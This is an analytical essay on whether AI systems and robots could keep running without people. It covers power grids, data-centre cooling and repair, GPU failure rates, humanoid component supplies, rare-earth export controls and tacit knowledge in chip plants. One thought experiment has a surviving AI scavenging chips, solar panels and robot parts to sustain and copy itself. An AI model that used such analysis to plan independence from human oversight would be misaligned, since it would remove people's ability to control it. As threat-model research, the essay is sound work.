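Gas-fired power stations need a steady flow of gas through pipelines, whose compressors also need power and maintenance. Coal stations usually have enough coal stockpiled for weeks or months, but they rely on people to maintain the machinery that moves it into the boilers. Nuclear reactors typically run for 18 to 24 months between refuellings, though without operators a fault or grid disturbance would probably shut them down much sooner. Hydroelectric dams, wind turbines and solar panels need no fuel deliveries and could keep some places supplied with electricity for longer.

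The grid also has to match supply with demand from second to second. Automatic controls handle small changes, while people schedule the power stations and restore lines after faults. If several stations shut down together, protective equipment can disconnect others and cause a wider blackout. Much of this control is information work, which capable AI systems might take over if they had access to the control rooms. They would still need robots to clear a fallen tree or replace a burnt-out switch.

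If everyone disappeared, the power grid would probably fail within days or weeks. A data centre that loses grid power runs on batteries for a few minutes and then on diesel generators, which often have fuel for only a day or two. Most of today's AI systems would therefore stop within days of the blackout, even though their chips would still have years of life left.

At a site with its own solar panels and batteries, cooling might be the next thing to fail. Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and servers shut down within minutes without cooling. Turyshev's one-megawatt design has 40 pumps and 300 valves or thermal controllers. He assumes that 4% of the pumps and 0.6% of the valves and controllers fail each year, or one failure every three or four months. He divides the cooling into separate loops so that a single failure stops only part of the data centre. On the ground, a site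 that evaporates water for cooling would also need a water supply and clean filters.

Transformers, which change the voltage of electricity on its way from power stations to users, last much longer. Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market* gives a design life of 35 to 40 years and describes a replacement programme in the United States that will take decades. The often-repeated claim that the average American transformer is more than 40 years old is less reliable because it usually combines figures for two different groups of transformers, according to ReliaMag's *The Aging Transformer Fleet*.

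Transformers are hard to replace because new ones take so long to arrive. ReliaMag reports that in 2010 a large transformer from an American maker took 5 to 12 months. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie found that the average wait rose from about 50 weeks in 2021 to 120 weeks in 2024. Its *Mind the gap* gives averages for the second quarter of 2025 of 128 weeks for power transformers, 143 weeks for the units that connect power stations to the grid, and 44 weeks for switchgear. By early 2026 the wait for the power-station units had passed 160 weeks, ColoradoBiz reports. Demand for those units has grown by 274% since 2019, according to Power Magazine, which also cites an estimated 30% shortfall in the American supply of power transformers for 2025.

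These waits have a large effect on availability. A power station might depend on one transformer that fails once in 40 years on average. If robots could install an on-site spare in a month, the station would be available 99.8% of the time. With a three-year wait for a replacement, that would fall to 93%. A grid with 1,000 such transformers would need about 25 new ones every year. A smaller machine economy might face a shorter queue for transformers, but it would have to run the factories that make them.

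### How long AI chips last

If the power stayed on, the chips would wear out over years. AI Impacts estimates that a GPU lasts five to seven years. *How long can Big Tech’s AI bet really last?* (2025) cites a physical life of five to ten years and an economic life of three to five, which is shorter because owners replace working chips with more efficient ones. Machines that could not get new chips would keep using the old ones, so the physical life is the relevant figure.

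A much lower figure of one to three years comes from remarks by an unnamed Google engineer, reported by Tom's Hardware in 2024. The software engineer Sean Goedecke traced the remarks to an anonymous investor's post, which seems to quote a paid interview. In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, Goedecke points out that the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that the company had never retired a server with A100 GPUs, which went on sale in 2020. Google has also claimed to have eight-year-old AI chips in constant use. Company executives have an interest in making their hardware sound durable, but there are independent records too.

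The best long record comes from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. *SSH-Net* (2026), a study of how to predict chip failures, uses data on 19,319 of its GPUs. In 1,127 of them the first failure was a lost connection to the rest of the computer, and in 3,093 it was a memory error that the chip could not correct. Together these make up 22% of the GPUs. GPUs at the top of each cabinet failed more often, because cold air entered at the bottom and had warmed by the time it reached them. Goedecke notes that more than 95% of the GPUs at the bottom survived for three years, and more than 90% of those in the best positions survived for six. Poor cooling would therefore shorten the life of a data centre's chips even if it never stopped the servers.

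Newer chips run hotter and harder. While training Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs, Meta recorded 148 interruptions from GPU faults and 72 from GPU memory in 54 days. Tom's Hardware converts this to an annual failure rate of about 9%, but many interruptions do not permanently disable a chip. *DumpsterCluster* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a year of running 128 second-hand GPUs, of a type first sold in 2018, with 58 incidents. A reset cleared 50, and the other eight required replacing five CPUs, two network cards and one GPU. The paper reports a 6.25% device failure rate, which is all eight failures divided by 128 GPUs. The rate for GPUs alone was under 1%. The team had tested the chips beforehand and rejected weak ones, so an unselected batch would probably do worse.

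Thousands of chips working on one task will have frequent failures even if each chip rarely fails. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of training on 504 GPUs, cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 would have a failure every 30 minutes, or one per GPU every 5.7 years. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues at Google, 2026) gives 15 to 18 minutes, or about one per GPU every three years. One failure can halt the whole training run because the chips have to stay synchronised. Running a finished model needs far fewer chips at once, so an AI system could keep operating in a decaying data centre long after training a large successor there had become impossible.

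A server is also more fragile than its chips. Wen and colleagues describe machines with more than 100 replaceable units, in which one failed component can stop the whole machine. If, for example, 9% of GPUs failed for good each year and a server stopped when any of its eight GPUs failed, only 2% of servers would still work after five years, although 62% of GPUs would. Robots that could move the working GPUs into complete sets of eight would recover most of that loss. At a failure rate of 1% a year, 67% of servers and 95% of GPUs would still work. Cannibalisation is most valuable where chips fail often, as long as the other parts of the server keep working.

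Some clusters have much higher failure rates. *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from chip failures, cites hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month at IBM, with many of the faults needing repair by the supplier. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025) cites research finding that the rate within one cluster can vary sevenfold over time. Spares stocked for an average year could therefore run out early in a year with more failures.

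### Data centres without technicians

One way to do without technicians is to build a data centre that needs no repair during its life. From 2018 to 2020, Microsoft ran a sealed container with more than 800 servers on the seabed off Orkney, in Scotland. It reported about one-eighth of the failure rate of similar servers on land, and suggested that the dry nitrogen inside and the absence of people knocking into equipment had helped. But nobody could replace failed servers, so the number in service could only decline, and the container still needed electricity from the shore.

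Ordinary data centres need frequent attention, though much of it involves software. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,168 GPUs at the University of Illinois over 855 days. The average GPU server was available 99.5% of the time, or out of service for about seven minutes a day. Some faults needed a manual reset, and one memory error lasted 17 days because no monitoring system triggered a reset. Cui and colleagues estimate that a larger system would need 5–20% extra capacity to cover such failures, or about a quarter of that if availability rose to 99.9%.

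Companies are quickly automating the software side of repair. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a training cluster of about 2,000 AI chips in which the share of hardware failures after which the system got the training job running again without people rose from 43% in March 2025 to 98% in July. The time to repair a broken machine still depended mainly on when an outside company could service its chips. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* assumes that replacing a failed GPU takes three to five days and says this may be too low. Cao and colleagues report that buyers have waited more than 6 to 12 months for new GPUs during shortages.

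AI can now do much of the diagnosis as well. Google's HardwareDx, which had been running for six months in more than 50 clusters when Wen and colleagues described it, works as part of a cycle:

1. A monitoring system notices a fault and takes the machine out of service.
2. Tests run on the machine for many hours.
3. HardwareDx uses the results, and a map of how the components connect, to pick out the faulty part and suggest a repair.
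4. A technician carries out the repair.
5. The machine goes through the tests again, and the cycle repeats until it passes.

Often the technician only has to pull out a component and push it back in. HardwareDx finds more than 95% of faulty components, and more than 95% of the components it flags are faulty. It has cut downtime for machines with GPUs by 18.3%. Expert technicians take over when repeated repair attempts fail, and experts spend months labelling faults for each new type of machine. Without people, an AI system would have to learn new faults from its own repair attempts. HardwareDx already learns partly from records of which past repairs worked.

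Physical repair is less advanced. Meta has been testing two-armed robots from Watney Robotics on network cables at its data centre in Altoona, Iowa, since June 2025. The robots are still slower than technicians and work under supervision, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026), which draws on WIRED's reporting. Meta is also testing an arm from Kinova that turns servers off and on, and machines from ABB that reseat components. Meta's inventory robots have trouble with corners and cables, and their greyscale cameras cannot tell a green warning light from a red one. Workers sometimes have to move robots between buildings by hand.

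One Meta worker told WIRED that a successful cable-swapping robot could remove up to 80% of the work in some jobs, but no such robot exists yet. Meta has acknowledged internally that its robots are not equipped for the dense cabling of Nvidia's GB300 systems, and Helen Oleynikova, who runs Exclaim Robotics, said the industry has had many pilots and demonstrations but "no provable working solution". The robots' slow pace is a smaller obstacle than their need for a supervisor in difficult cases, because a robot that took several times as long as a technician could still keep up by working all day and night.

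Robots would have to replace fairly few technicians, even at the largest data centres. Meta's $50 billion Hyperion data centre in Louisiana is expected to have about 1,000 permanent jobs, according to Information Age's *Meta's robots threaten data centre jobs*. But technicians deal with many different faults in equipment designed for human hands.

Some companies are instead changing the equipment to suit robots. SoftBank (2025) has designed a server rack for robots to handle and planned to test it, along with robots that carry the servers, at a new data centre in Tomakomai, in northern Japan. In Turyshev's design for an orbital data centre, each replaceable unit has standard connections that a robot can reach. He argues that designers should make repairs simple and repeatable instead of expecting general AI to make up for hardware that is hard to maintain. Robots could probably look after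 data centres designed this way sooner than they could look after today's, but they would still need a supply of new servers.

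## General-purpose components and the parts that are scarce

If factories stopped making spare parts, some would be much easier to find than others. A robot that needed a bearing could take one from a car or a washing machine, but it might not find a replacement finger motor that fits.

General-purpose components are standard parts, such as bearings, batteries, cameras and screws, that manufacturers make in large numbers for many different products. They are easy to confuse with general-purpose robots and general-purpose machine tools. A general-purpose robot, such as a humanoid, can do many kinds of work but may contain parts that no other product uses. A general-purpose machine tool, such as a lathe, can make many kinds of parts. Common components help machines that depend on stored or salvaged spares, while machine tools help those that have to make new parts.

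### One humanoid, taken apart

Chi, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstrating Berkeley Humanoid Lite*, give a full parts list for a small humanoid that anyone can build. It is 0.8 metres tall, weighs 16 kilograms and costs $4,312 in parts at American prices. Its 22 joint actuators account for 81% of that. Each of the ten larger ones costs $188:

- a drone motor, $129
- bearings, $23
- a circuit board to drive the motor, $19
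- a sensor that measures the motor's position, $3
- fasteners, cables and connectors, $10
- plastic parts from a desktop 3D printer, $4

The robot also has a $129 mini PC, a $70 battery and a $13 phone-quality motion sensor. Everything except the printed parts comes from ordinary online shops.

The list contains no precision reducer, the compact gearbox that turns a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. Chi and colleagues print a plastic gearbox instead. They chose a cycloidal design, in which a disc moves off-centre inside a ring, spreading the load over many teeth so that the rough finish of a cheap printer matters less. In a 60-hour test, one actuator lifted a half-kilogram weight about 108,000 times and was nearly as efficient at the end as at the start.

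The printed gears are less precise than metal ones. New actuators had up to 0.023 radians of backlash, or looseness between the gears, enough to let the end of a half-metre arm move about 11 millimetres. The backlash grew during the 60-hour test, which is equivalent to only two and a half days of continuous work. With a person guiding its arms, the robot could solve a Rubik's Cube, but plugging small connectors into a server would probably require better gears.

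Industrial humanoids use more specialised parts. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* puts the cost of parts at $30,000 to $150,000 per robot, of which actuators make up 40–60%. McKinsey also sorts the parts by risk of shortage.

| Risk of shortage | Parts | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Battery cells, cameras, standard bearings, ordinary motors, power electronics | Makers of cars and electronics already buy them in huge numbers |
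| Medium | Position sensors, motion sensors, some control electronics | Common versions may be too slow or unreliable for a robot that has to balance |
| High | Strain-wave gears, planetary roller screws, compact linear guides, force and touch sensors, rare-earth magnets | Few suppliers can meet the requirements, or one country dominates production |

Strain-wave gears are very compact reducers that work by flexing a thin metal ring. Planetary roller screws turn a motor's rotation into a strong push in a straight line. McKinsey also lists computing as a high risk, due to the lack of a complete, safety-certified control system for humanoids on the market rather than a scarcity of components.

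### How many humanoids the world's parts could supply

In Epoch AI's April 2026 study, Denain and Rivière estimated how many of each component the world makes in a year and divided by the number in one robot. The result is an upper limit on yearly robot production, because it assumes that robot makers get the entire supply.

Most parts are made in far larger numbers than would limit robot production. The world makes about 7 billion cameras, 31 billion microscopic sensors, tens of billions of bearings and 2 billion kilowatt-hours of batteries a year. A million humanoids would use less than 0.1% of the cameras. Supplies of precision parts would limit production at a much lower number of robots.

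| Component | What it does in a humanoid | Ceiling, humanoids a year |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | Gear down load-bearing joints such as the thighs | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | Gear down joints such as the elbows | 500,000 |
| Strain-wave gears | Gear down cramped joints such as the wrists | 1,000,000 |
| Torque sensors | Measure twisting force | 1,250,000 |
| High-resolution encoders | Measure the angle of a joint | 1,250,000 |
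| Planetary roller screws | Push and pull limbs | 1,500,000 |
| Servo motors | Move joints to a chosen position | 4,545,000 |

Denain and Rivière think the figures for the motors, screws and sensors are probably too low, because manufacturers publish little about their output.

At current output, reducers would limit production to about 500,000 humanoids a year. Each robot needs six planetary and four cycloidal reducers, and factories make about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, so both types would run out at 500,000 robots. About half of the 12 million strain-wave gears made each year would be left over. If engineers could use any type of reducer in any joint, the total of 17 million, at 22 per robot, would be enough for about 770,000 robots. The world made only about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, so reducers were not yet limiting production.

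These ceilings assume that no parts are used for repairs. Suppose that each humanoid wears out one of its six planetary reducers a year. A fleet of one million would then use a million of the world's annual output of three million reducers as spares, leaving enough for about 333,000 new robots. A fleet of three million would need the whole output for repairs and could not grow.

If robots had dexterous hands, the present output of reducers would be enough for fewer of them. Denain and Rivière based their figures on a robot with simple hands. They estimate that Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, has roughly 50 actuators per hand, and that such hands could at least triple a robot's need for reducers. Their count looks about double what it should be. McKinsey gives 50 for both hands together, and *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey, cites patent analyses showing 25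 in each forearm. Even so, 50 extra reducers would more than triple the 22 in the basic robot. If all 50 were strain-wave gears, present output would be enough for only about 190,000 robots a year. Factories set up to make gears for arms might also be unable to make the much smaller ones that fingers need. Some hands use tiny screws instead of gears, but those are also precision parts.

The motors inside such hands are also scarce. According to the survey, a hand that can make many separate movements contains 16 to 20 motors only 6 to 8 millimetres wide, and a few European companies lead the market. Chinese versions cost 30–40% as much but are not yet as good at the smallest sizes.

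Hands also wear out fast. The best ones are rated for 300,000 to 500,000 cycles, and a warehouse robot may grasp 8,000 to 10,000 objects a day, which suggests a life of one to two months. According to the survey, the ratings and the warehouse work may involve different loads, so this is only a rough guide. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, reports that Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, wants to make sure that Optimus does not wear out after a month of use. A robot whose hands lasted two months would need 12 new hands a year, and about 200 tiny motors for them unless repairers could reuse the old ones.

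Robots with simpler hands would avoid much of this problem. Denain and Rivière point out that warehouse work and light manufacturing often do not need full dexterity, and that better software has let simple grippers do precise tasks.

Reducer output could also grow. Reducers need accuracy to within micrometres, whereas advanced chips need nanometres, and reducer factories do not need clean rooms. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030. If demand surged, they think output could rise 10- to 30-fold by the end of 2030, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

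McKinsey is less optimistic about strain-wave gears, because each new production line needs special tools, measuring equipment and a long period of testing. It also says that suppliers will not build large production lines without large orders, and that robots are still too expensive to generate those orders. AI systems that ran the factories could build the lines without waiting for orders, but they would still have to do the engineering. Denain and Rivière's estimates assume that people do that work.

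### Why common parts would help

A machine that uses common parts can take them from products people have already made. Denain and Rivière estimate that factories produced 16 million drones in 2025. At four motors each, those drones contain 64 million motors, enough for almost three million robots with 22 joints. Many of the motors would be too weak for a robot's legs, but the count covers only one product in one year.

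Standard sizes also make parts interchangeable. Chi and colleagues designed their larger actuator around a widely available bearing, so a bearing of that size from any maker should fit. Their actuators need only power and a data connection, and the same ones can form a robot with two legs, four legs or wheels. A robot could therefore take a working joint from a broken machine of a different shape, which would make cannibalisation more useful than in a fleet where each model has its own parts.

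Salvaged electronics can replace several components at once. *PhoneBot* (2026) describes a 48-centimetre humanoid that uses a smartphone as its camera, motion sensor and main computer. Its 13 joints still need purchased motors. Old phones could supply many robots with cameras and computers, but not with the motors for their joints.

If the right part is unavailable, a different one may work. *Arcadian* (2026) describes a 1.11-metre humanoid that costs about $6,800 and is designed without custom circuit boards, custom actuators or parts that need computer-controlled milling. Its owner can reprint many of the structural parts when they break. Larger robots could use the same approach, but a substitute part changes how a robot moves, so its control software has to adapt.

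In *Securing the Robotics Supply Chain* (2026), Bethel, Christensen and colleagues call for research into robots that can measure their own behaviour after a change of parts and adjust to it. They point out that specifications often include quirks of one supplier's design that the robot does not need. Nobody has systematically measured how much looseness in the gears or wear in the sensors a robot's software can tolerate before its work suffers. If it can tolerate a lot, many more salvaged parts would be good enough.

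As an extreme case of this argument, suppose everyone dies and one AI system, as able as a brilliant engineer, survives on a chip with its own solar panel and two robots under its control. The robots can run another copy of the AI system whenever they scavenge another chip and panel, and they gain another worker whenever they assemble a robot from scavenged parts.

These machines do not use the grid, so they could keep running even if the power stations failed within weeks. Many home solar systems shut down in a blackout because their electronics need a signal from the grid. A skilled electrical engineer could probably get around that with car batteries, wire and the electronics already attached to the panels, so an AI system with the same skill and capable robots could too. The amounts of power are manageable. A data-centre GPU that draws 700 watts all day uses about 17 kilowatt-hours, roughly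 what ten ordinary solar panels produce in a day, and one electric-car battery could keep it running overnight.

The thought experiment makes a good case that a few AI systems could outlast the grid if their robots could already do skilled electrical work on unfamiliar equipment. It does not show that they could last indefinitely. Salvage is finite, so they would have to rebuild mines and factories before the useful parts ran out. They might manage this, though slowly, and common parts would give them more time to do it.

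### What makes common parts common

The main objection to relying on common parts is that they are cheap and plentiful only because a whole economy makes them. McKinsey attributes the large supply of motors, bearings and power electronics partly to the electric-car industry, which has already paid for the factories. Prices vary with local industry. The bearings for one of Chi and colleagues' larger actuators cost $23 in the United States and $4 in China. A set of actuators for a humanoid cost about $22,000 from China in 2025 and $58,000 from elsewhere, according to Morgan Stanley estimates in UA.News' *China to restrict robot exports from December 29* (2026).

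Even a plain steel bearing depends on a long supply chain. Miners dig up iron and chromium ore, a steelworks makes the alloy, and grinding machines shape the balls and rings to within a few micrometres. A chemical plant makes the grease. A machine economy with a warehouse full of bearings could do without this chain for years, but it would need all of it once the bearings ran out.

A common part can still be very hard to make. Cameras are among the most plentiful parts in the world, but every digital camera contains an image sensor made in a chip plant. For machines without a chip plant, cameras would be vitamin parts, like the imported electronics of the lunar factories.

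If people disappeared, so would most of the demand that supports these factories. A bearing plant might have far more capacity than the remaining machines needed, but robots would still have to maintain enough of the plant to keep production going. They could instead make bearings in small batches on general-purpose machine tools such as lathes and grinders, as long as they could still get steel and repair the tools. This would take much more work per bearing, but that might be acceptable if there were robots to spare.

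The United States has struggled to rebuild even part of such a chain, although it has plenty of engineers and money. Bethel and colleagues report that robots assembled there still rely on foreign motors, sensors and wiring, and that nobody in the country winds the motors that move humanoids. American makers cannot supply some basic motor parts even in the small quantities a laboratory needs. Switching to a supplier in another country does not always help, because that supplier may depend on the same factory several steps back in the supply chain. An American effort to build up domestic drone production began in 2020 and is still incomplete. Low foreign prices explain part of the difficulty. Machines trying to survive could ignore prices, but they would still need the missing factories and skills.

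### Rare-earth magnets and export controls

Since 2025, export controls have made it harder for robot makers to buy rare-earth magnets. Most compact electric motors contain these permanent magnets, made with metals such as neodymium, because they produce a strong field in a small space. According to Fortune, Musk has said that Tesla's cars can mostly do without them, but that the motors in Optimus's arms, which must fit in a tight space, need them to avoid overheating or breaking. A weaker magnet would require a larger motor, which would add weight for the arm to lift. McKinsey estimates that China does about 69% of the world's rare-earth mining and has 90% of the capacity to process the metals and make magnets.

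In April 2025 China began to require export licences for seven rare-earth elements and for magnets that contain them. Within weeks, Musk said that the "magnet issue" had affected production of Optimus, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Humanoid Robot Plan Hampered by China Rare Earth Curbs* (2025). China announced much wider controls in October 2025 and suspended them the next month. The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that the suspension now lasts until 10 January 2027. The April 2025 licence requirement is still in force.

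The controls have not caused a worldwide shortage. China exported a record quantity of magnets in the first half of 2026, but it held back supplies to the United States and placed new restrictions on Japan (Hsiao, *China's magnet exports hit record highs*, 2026). Exports to the United States fell to 512 tonnes in August, 13% less than a year earlier (MiningMX, *China rare earth exports to US fall ahead of summit*, 2026). They recovered to 604 tonnes in September, while Japan received only 172 tonnes, according to Chinese customs data reported by 최 in *中 희토류 영구자석 수출 EU·미국 늘리고 일본은 19% 감축*.

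These are large amounts compared with what robots need. If a humanoid contained three kilograms of magnets, 604 tonnes would be enough for about 200,000 humanoids. But car makers and other manufacturers want the same magnets, and a company without a licence for the type it needs can't get them, however large the total is.

Tesla has started production despite the controls, and by October 2026 the first robots had come off a line designed to make up to a million a year. The Russian-language report *Tesla запустила серийное производство человекоподобных роботов Optimus в Калифорнии* (2026) lists magnet supplies among the project's remaining problems and mentions about 10,000 components and production details that Tesla has to get right. The hands, gears and software have also caused trouble, so it is hard to say how much of the delay is due to magnets.

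Rare earths are also present in products that few people would associate with them. After the controls began, Chinese makers of pill boxes and printed billboards asked their government whether they needed export licences because their products contained small magnets, according to The Business Times' *As Trump reins in China tech curbs*. Such products would give a machine economy more magnets to salvage, but a shortage could also affect parts that seem unrelated to rare earths.

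China has since extended its controls from materials to finished joints. From 29 December 2026, exporters will need licences for certain legged robots and for some of the joints designed for them, which combine a motor, reducer, encoder and drive. The rules cover joints that produce more than 200 newton-metres of torque and more than 100 newton-metres per kilogram of their own weight, according to Global Times' *China to impose export controls on certain legged robots* (2026). They also cover technology for dexterous hands. Chinese companies made 97% of the humanoids shipped in the first three quarters of 2026, The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026) reports, so robot makers elsewhere have few established alternatives.

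During an export ban, people still run the mines and factories, and a company can still negotiate. In a world without people, AI systems that controlled those factories would not need a licence, but they would have to do every job from mining the ore to finishing the magnet.

The search for samarium, a rare earth used in heat-resistant magnets for missiles, gives a better idea of how far stocks and salvage can go. Jacobs reports in *Missile-grade magnets at risk as China tightens grip on rare earths* that Arnold Magnetic Technologies, an American magnet maker, had stored more than a year's supply before the controls began. As that ran down, a British metals company found samarium nitrate that had sat in a French factory for decades, enough to supply a group of American customers for more than another year. The nitrate had to be refined and turned into metal before it could be used in magnets.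 The factory's owner, Solvay, still had the equipment and expertise to refine it, although it had stopped separating rare earths in France about 20 years earlier, and the British company had an old furnace that could turn the refined material into metal.

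## Computer chips and unwritten know-how

Solvay could refine old samarium because it had kept the equipment and the expertise. Both are much harder to replace for computer chips, so people who plan self-sufficient industries usually expect chips to be the last part that machines learn to make.

In the six-generation lunar industry that Metzger and colleagues designed, the third generation of machines makes circuit boards but still imports the chips. The fourth builds lithography machines, and the fifth is the first to make chips. They left chips until late because the equipment for making them is heavy and complex and would use up much of a young industry's resources. But chips weigh very little, so a single plant on the Moon could supply every other site.

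### From quartz to a working chip

An advanced chip goes through thousands of process steps, and a few companies or places dominate nearly every stage.

| Stage | What happens | Main suppliers | Equipment that needs specialist servicing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quartz | Miners dig and purify quartz for the crucibles that hold molten silicon | Mines at Spruce Pine, North Carolina | Purification plant |
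| Wafers | Furnaces grow a large silicon crystal, and saws cut it into discs | Shin-Etsu and SUMCO (Japan) | Crystal furnaces, polishers |
| Lithography | Light prints the circuit pattern | ASML (Netherlands), with German optics and lasers | Light sources, mirrors |
| Deposition and etching | Machines add thin films and cut the pattern into them | Applied Materials and Lam Research (US), Tokyo Electron (Japan) | Vacuum chambers, pumps |
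| Packaging | Machines join processors and memory in one unit | TSMC and ASE (Taiwan) | Bonding machines |
| Testing | Testers send signals through each chip and reject faulty ones | Advantest (Japan), Teradyne (US) | Testers, probes |

Spruce Pine supplies roughly 70–90% of the world's semiconductor-grade quartz, according to The Machine Behind AI's *Chapter 22*, part of an anonymous online report. Most of the silicon in chips comes from more common quartz, but it is melted in crucibles made from the purer kind, because an impure crucible would contaminate the crystal. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips for Nvidia and Apple, has more than 90% of the market for the most advanced chips, according to FSInsight's *A Chip on Every Shoulder* (2025).

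The most specialised machines print patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML makes them. Inside each one, a laser hits droplets of molten tin, which give off the light, and mirrors focus it on the wafer in a vacuum. Tin gradually dirties the nearest mirror, so engineers have to clean or replace it. TBPN Digest's *Chips or energy* (2026) puts ASML's output at roughly 50 machines a year, priced at about $350 million each. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, an essay by a Samsung engineer at one of the company's American plants, gives 65 a year but elsewhere gives 65 a quarter, which is far too high. Each machine weighs 180 tons. Assembly takes four to five months, or seven to nine with installation, and customers wait 12 to 18 months for delivery.

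Chipmakers can avoid extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines by using older deep ultraviolet ones and printing each layer in several passes. Every extra pass needs more etching, which is one reason the consultancy Deloitte expects etching equipment to become a new chokepoint. Its list of chokepoints also includes masks (the plates that carry the circuit pattern), lenses, special gases such as silane, and minerals such as gallium. Chinese researchers have outlined a way to make chips of the 3-nanometre class and beyond with the older machines, according to DIGITIMES's *Weekly news roundup* (2026). Their outline is a long way from a working production line, but it suggests that EUV may not be the only route to advanced chips.

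### What people still do in a chip plant

In a modern plant, automated carriers on overhead tracks move wafers between machines in sealed boxes, and the machines load and process them automatically. The Samsung engineer describes plants for advanced chips as fully automated except for equipment maintenance and repair. People are also a source of dirt in rooms where the limit is 10 or 100 particles of half a micron or larger per cubic foot of air.

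A typical chip plant has hundreds of processing machines that each need regular, complex maintenance, according to a company announcement in Semiconductor Digest. Technicians open vacuum chambers, clean off deposits, replace worn rings and seals, and check that the machine works as it did before. A wrong seal can ruin many wafers before anyone notices.

Lam Research, which makes etching machines, introduced a maintenance robot called Dextro in 2024. Its single arm can reach 85 centimetres and lift five kilograms. According to Lam's figures, reported by The Robot Report, Dextro fits some replaceable parts more than twice as accurately as people do, and it tightens the bolts of vacuum seals, a job that people get wrong up to 5% of the time. Several advanced plants already use it, but a human operator controls the robot (Price, 2024, *Lam Research Introduces Dextro*), so it makes technicians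 more accurate without replacing them.

Chipmakers now want robots to do more of the work in their plants. On 1 September 2026 Samsung set up a permanent team to develop robots for its chip plants, and maintenance will probably be their first job. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung forms team dedicated to developing robots for chip plants* (2026), the team is still planning the robots' routes and collecting data, and it first has to standardise maintenance procedures because they differ from machine to machine. That month, TSMC's chief information officer named replacing parts, precision cleaning, restocking supplies and preventive maintenance as possible uses for robots. According to UDN's *台積電運用 AI 策略解密 資訊長提下世代機器人應用2關鍵* (2026), he also called for chipmaking machines that robots can easily service. If equipment makers do this, maintenance could become much easier to automate, though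 the new designs would take years to replace the old ones.

The other big job is raising the yield, which is the percentage of chips that work. A change at step 50 can cause a defect that appears only at step 350, and some defects show up only when a plant processes a thousand wafers a day. Engineers look for patterns in the data, change a setting and run more wafers. AI already does part of this work. The Samsung engineer builds such systems, and TSMC uses AI to look for trouble spots and improve yields. No simulation can yet replace running real wafers, because nobody fully understands how all the steps affect one another.

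### If the industry's staff vanished

Timothy B. Lee doubts that machines and manuals would be enough to keep chip production going. In his conversation with Cotra, he thought that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity could take decades to restart the plants. Thousands of people in Taiwan each know something very specific, such as the settings that stop one machine from causing one fault. Such unwritten know-how is called tacit knowledge.

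Cotra replied that companies will already have trained AI systems on this work, because automating it is profitable. Cotra also said that AI systems may become good enough learners to work it out again by reading the textbooks, doing the job badly at first and improving through trial and error.

Some evidence suggests that companies are collecting this know-how. Samsung has built a platform that shares live production data with the makers of its equipment and components. TechNews's *不再讓工會罷工掐脖子* (2026), a Taiwanese report based on Korean coverage, describes the platform as groundwork for a plant with no staff. TSMC has started packaging its knowledge of chip design for AI agents, which it expects to make digital circuit design three to five times as productive, according to Hardwareluxx's *TSMC Europe OIP 2026* (2026). But design is mostly computer work and is much easier to record than the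 way a technician fits a seal.

The knowledge is also spread across many companies that keep it secret from one another. An AI system trained in TSMC's plants might know which settings to use on an EUV machine without knowing how to polish its mirrors. Clara Collier, who moderated the conversation, pointed out that there may be less incentive to train AI on the many small industries further up the supply chain. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do those jobs, so her first reply depends on her second for that part of the chain.

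Chip companies' efforts to copy their plants in other countries are a partial test of how much production depends on unwritten know-how. Intel long had a policy of copying its plants exactly, down to details that seemed irrelevant, because its engineers could not always tell which details affected the yield. TSMC began building its first advanced plant in Arizona in 2021. It sent hundreds of American engineers to Taiwan for training, but it warned of a delay because too few local workers could install the equipment, and it brought in experienced technicians from Taiwan. The plant reached volume production at the end of 2024. By late that year, the head of TSMC's American business was reporting a yield about four percentage points higher than at similar plants in Taiwan.

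The Arizona plant is good evidence that a new workforce can learn to run an advanced chip plant within a few years. But those workers learned from people who already knew how, and the original plants were still running for comparison. The example is therefore weak evidence that anybody could recover the know-how after the experts had gone.

Nuclear weapons provide a case closer to Lee's. When the United States tried to resume making a classified material known as Fogbank, few records remained and most of the original staff had left. Engineers rebuilt the process, but the product did not work properly. They eventually found that the old process had depended on an impurity, which modern cleaning methods removed. The original makers had never realised it mattered, so even their perfect notes would have left it out. The engineers solved the problem in years rather than decades, but they were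 recovering only one material, whereas a chip plant uses hundreds.

China's work on lithography is a larger test. TechSoda's *The semiconductor supercycle* quotes a think tank's finding that Chinese laboratories have reverse-engineered parts of an EUV machine. They did this without ASML's help, which supports Cotra's second reply. However, they had older machines to study and an existing chip industry with skilled workers. Reverse-engineering parts of a machine also falls short of building one that makes chips reliably.

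Trial and error would take AI systems a long time even if they could think very quickly. A wafer can take months to pass through an advanced plant. If one pass takes three months, and solving a problem takes eight passes in a row, the work takes two years however fast the analysis is. Plants can shorten the search by testing many settings side by side, and engineers often run only a few steps on test wafers, but this does not help with faults that appear only at the end of the full process. Even with experienced staff, leading-edge plants have historically needed one to two years to reach a good yield. Y.J. Mii, one of TSMC's operating chiefs, has made the related point that advanced processes have no ready-made answers (Chen, 2026, *Advanced processes have no ready-made answers, says TSMC's COO*).

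Lee's estimate of "decades" seems plausible for AI systems that took over an idle plant with only the manuals. It seems too long for AI systems that were already diagnosing faults, adjusting settings and controlling repair robots when the people disappeared, because they would have little to restart. They would still lose the outside specialists who service the equipment, and might not discover what those specialists knew until something broke.

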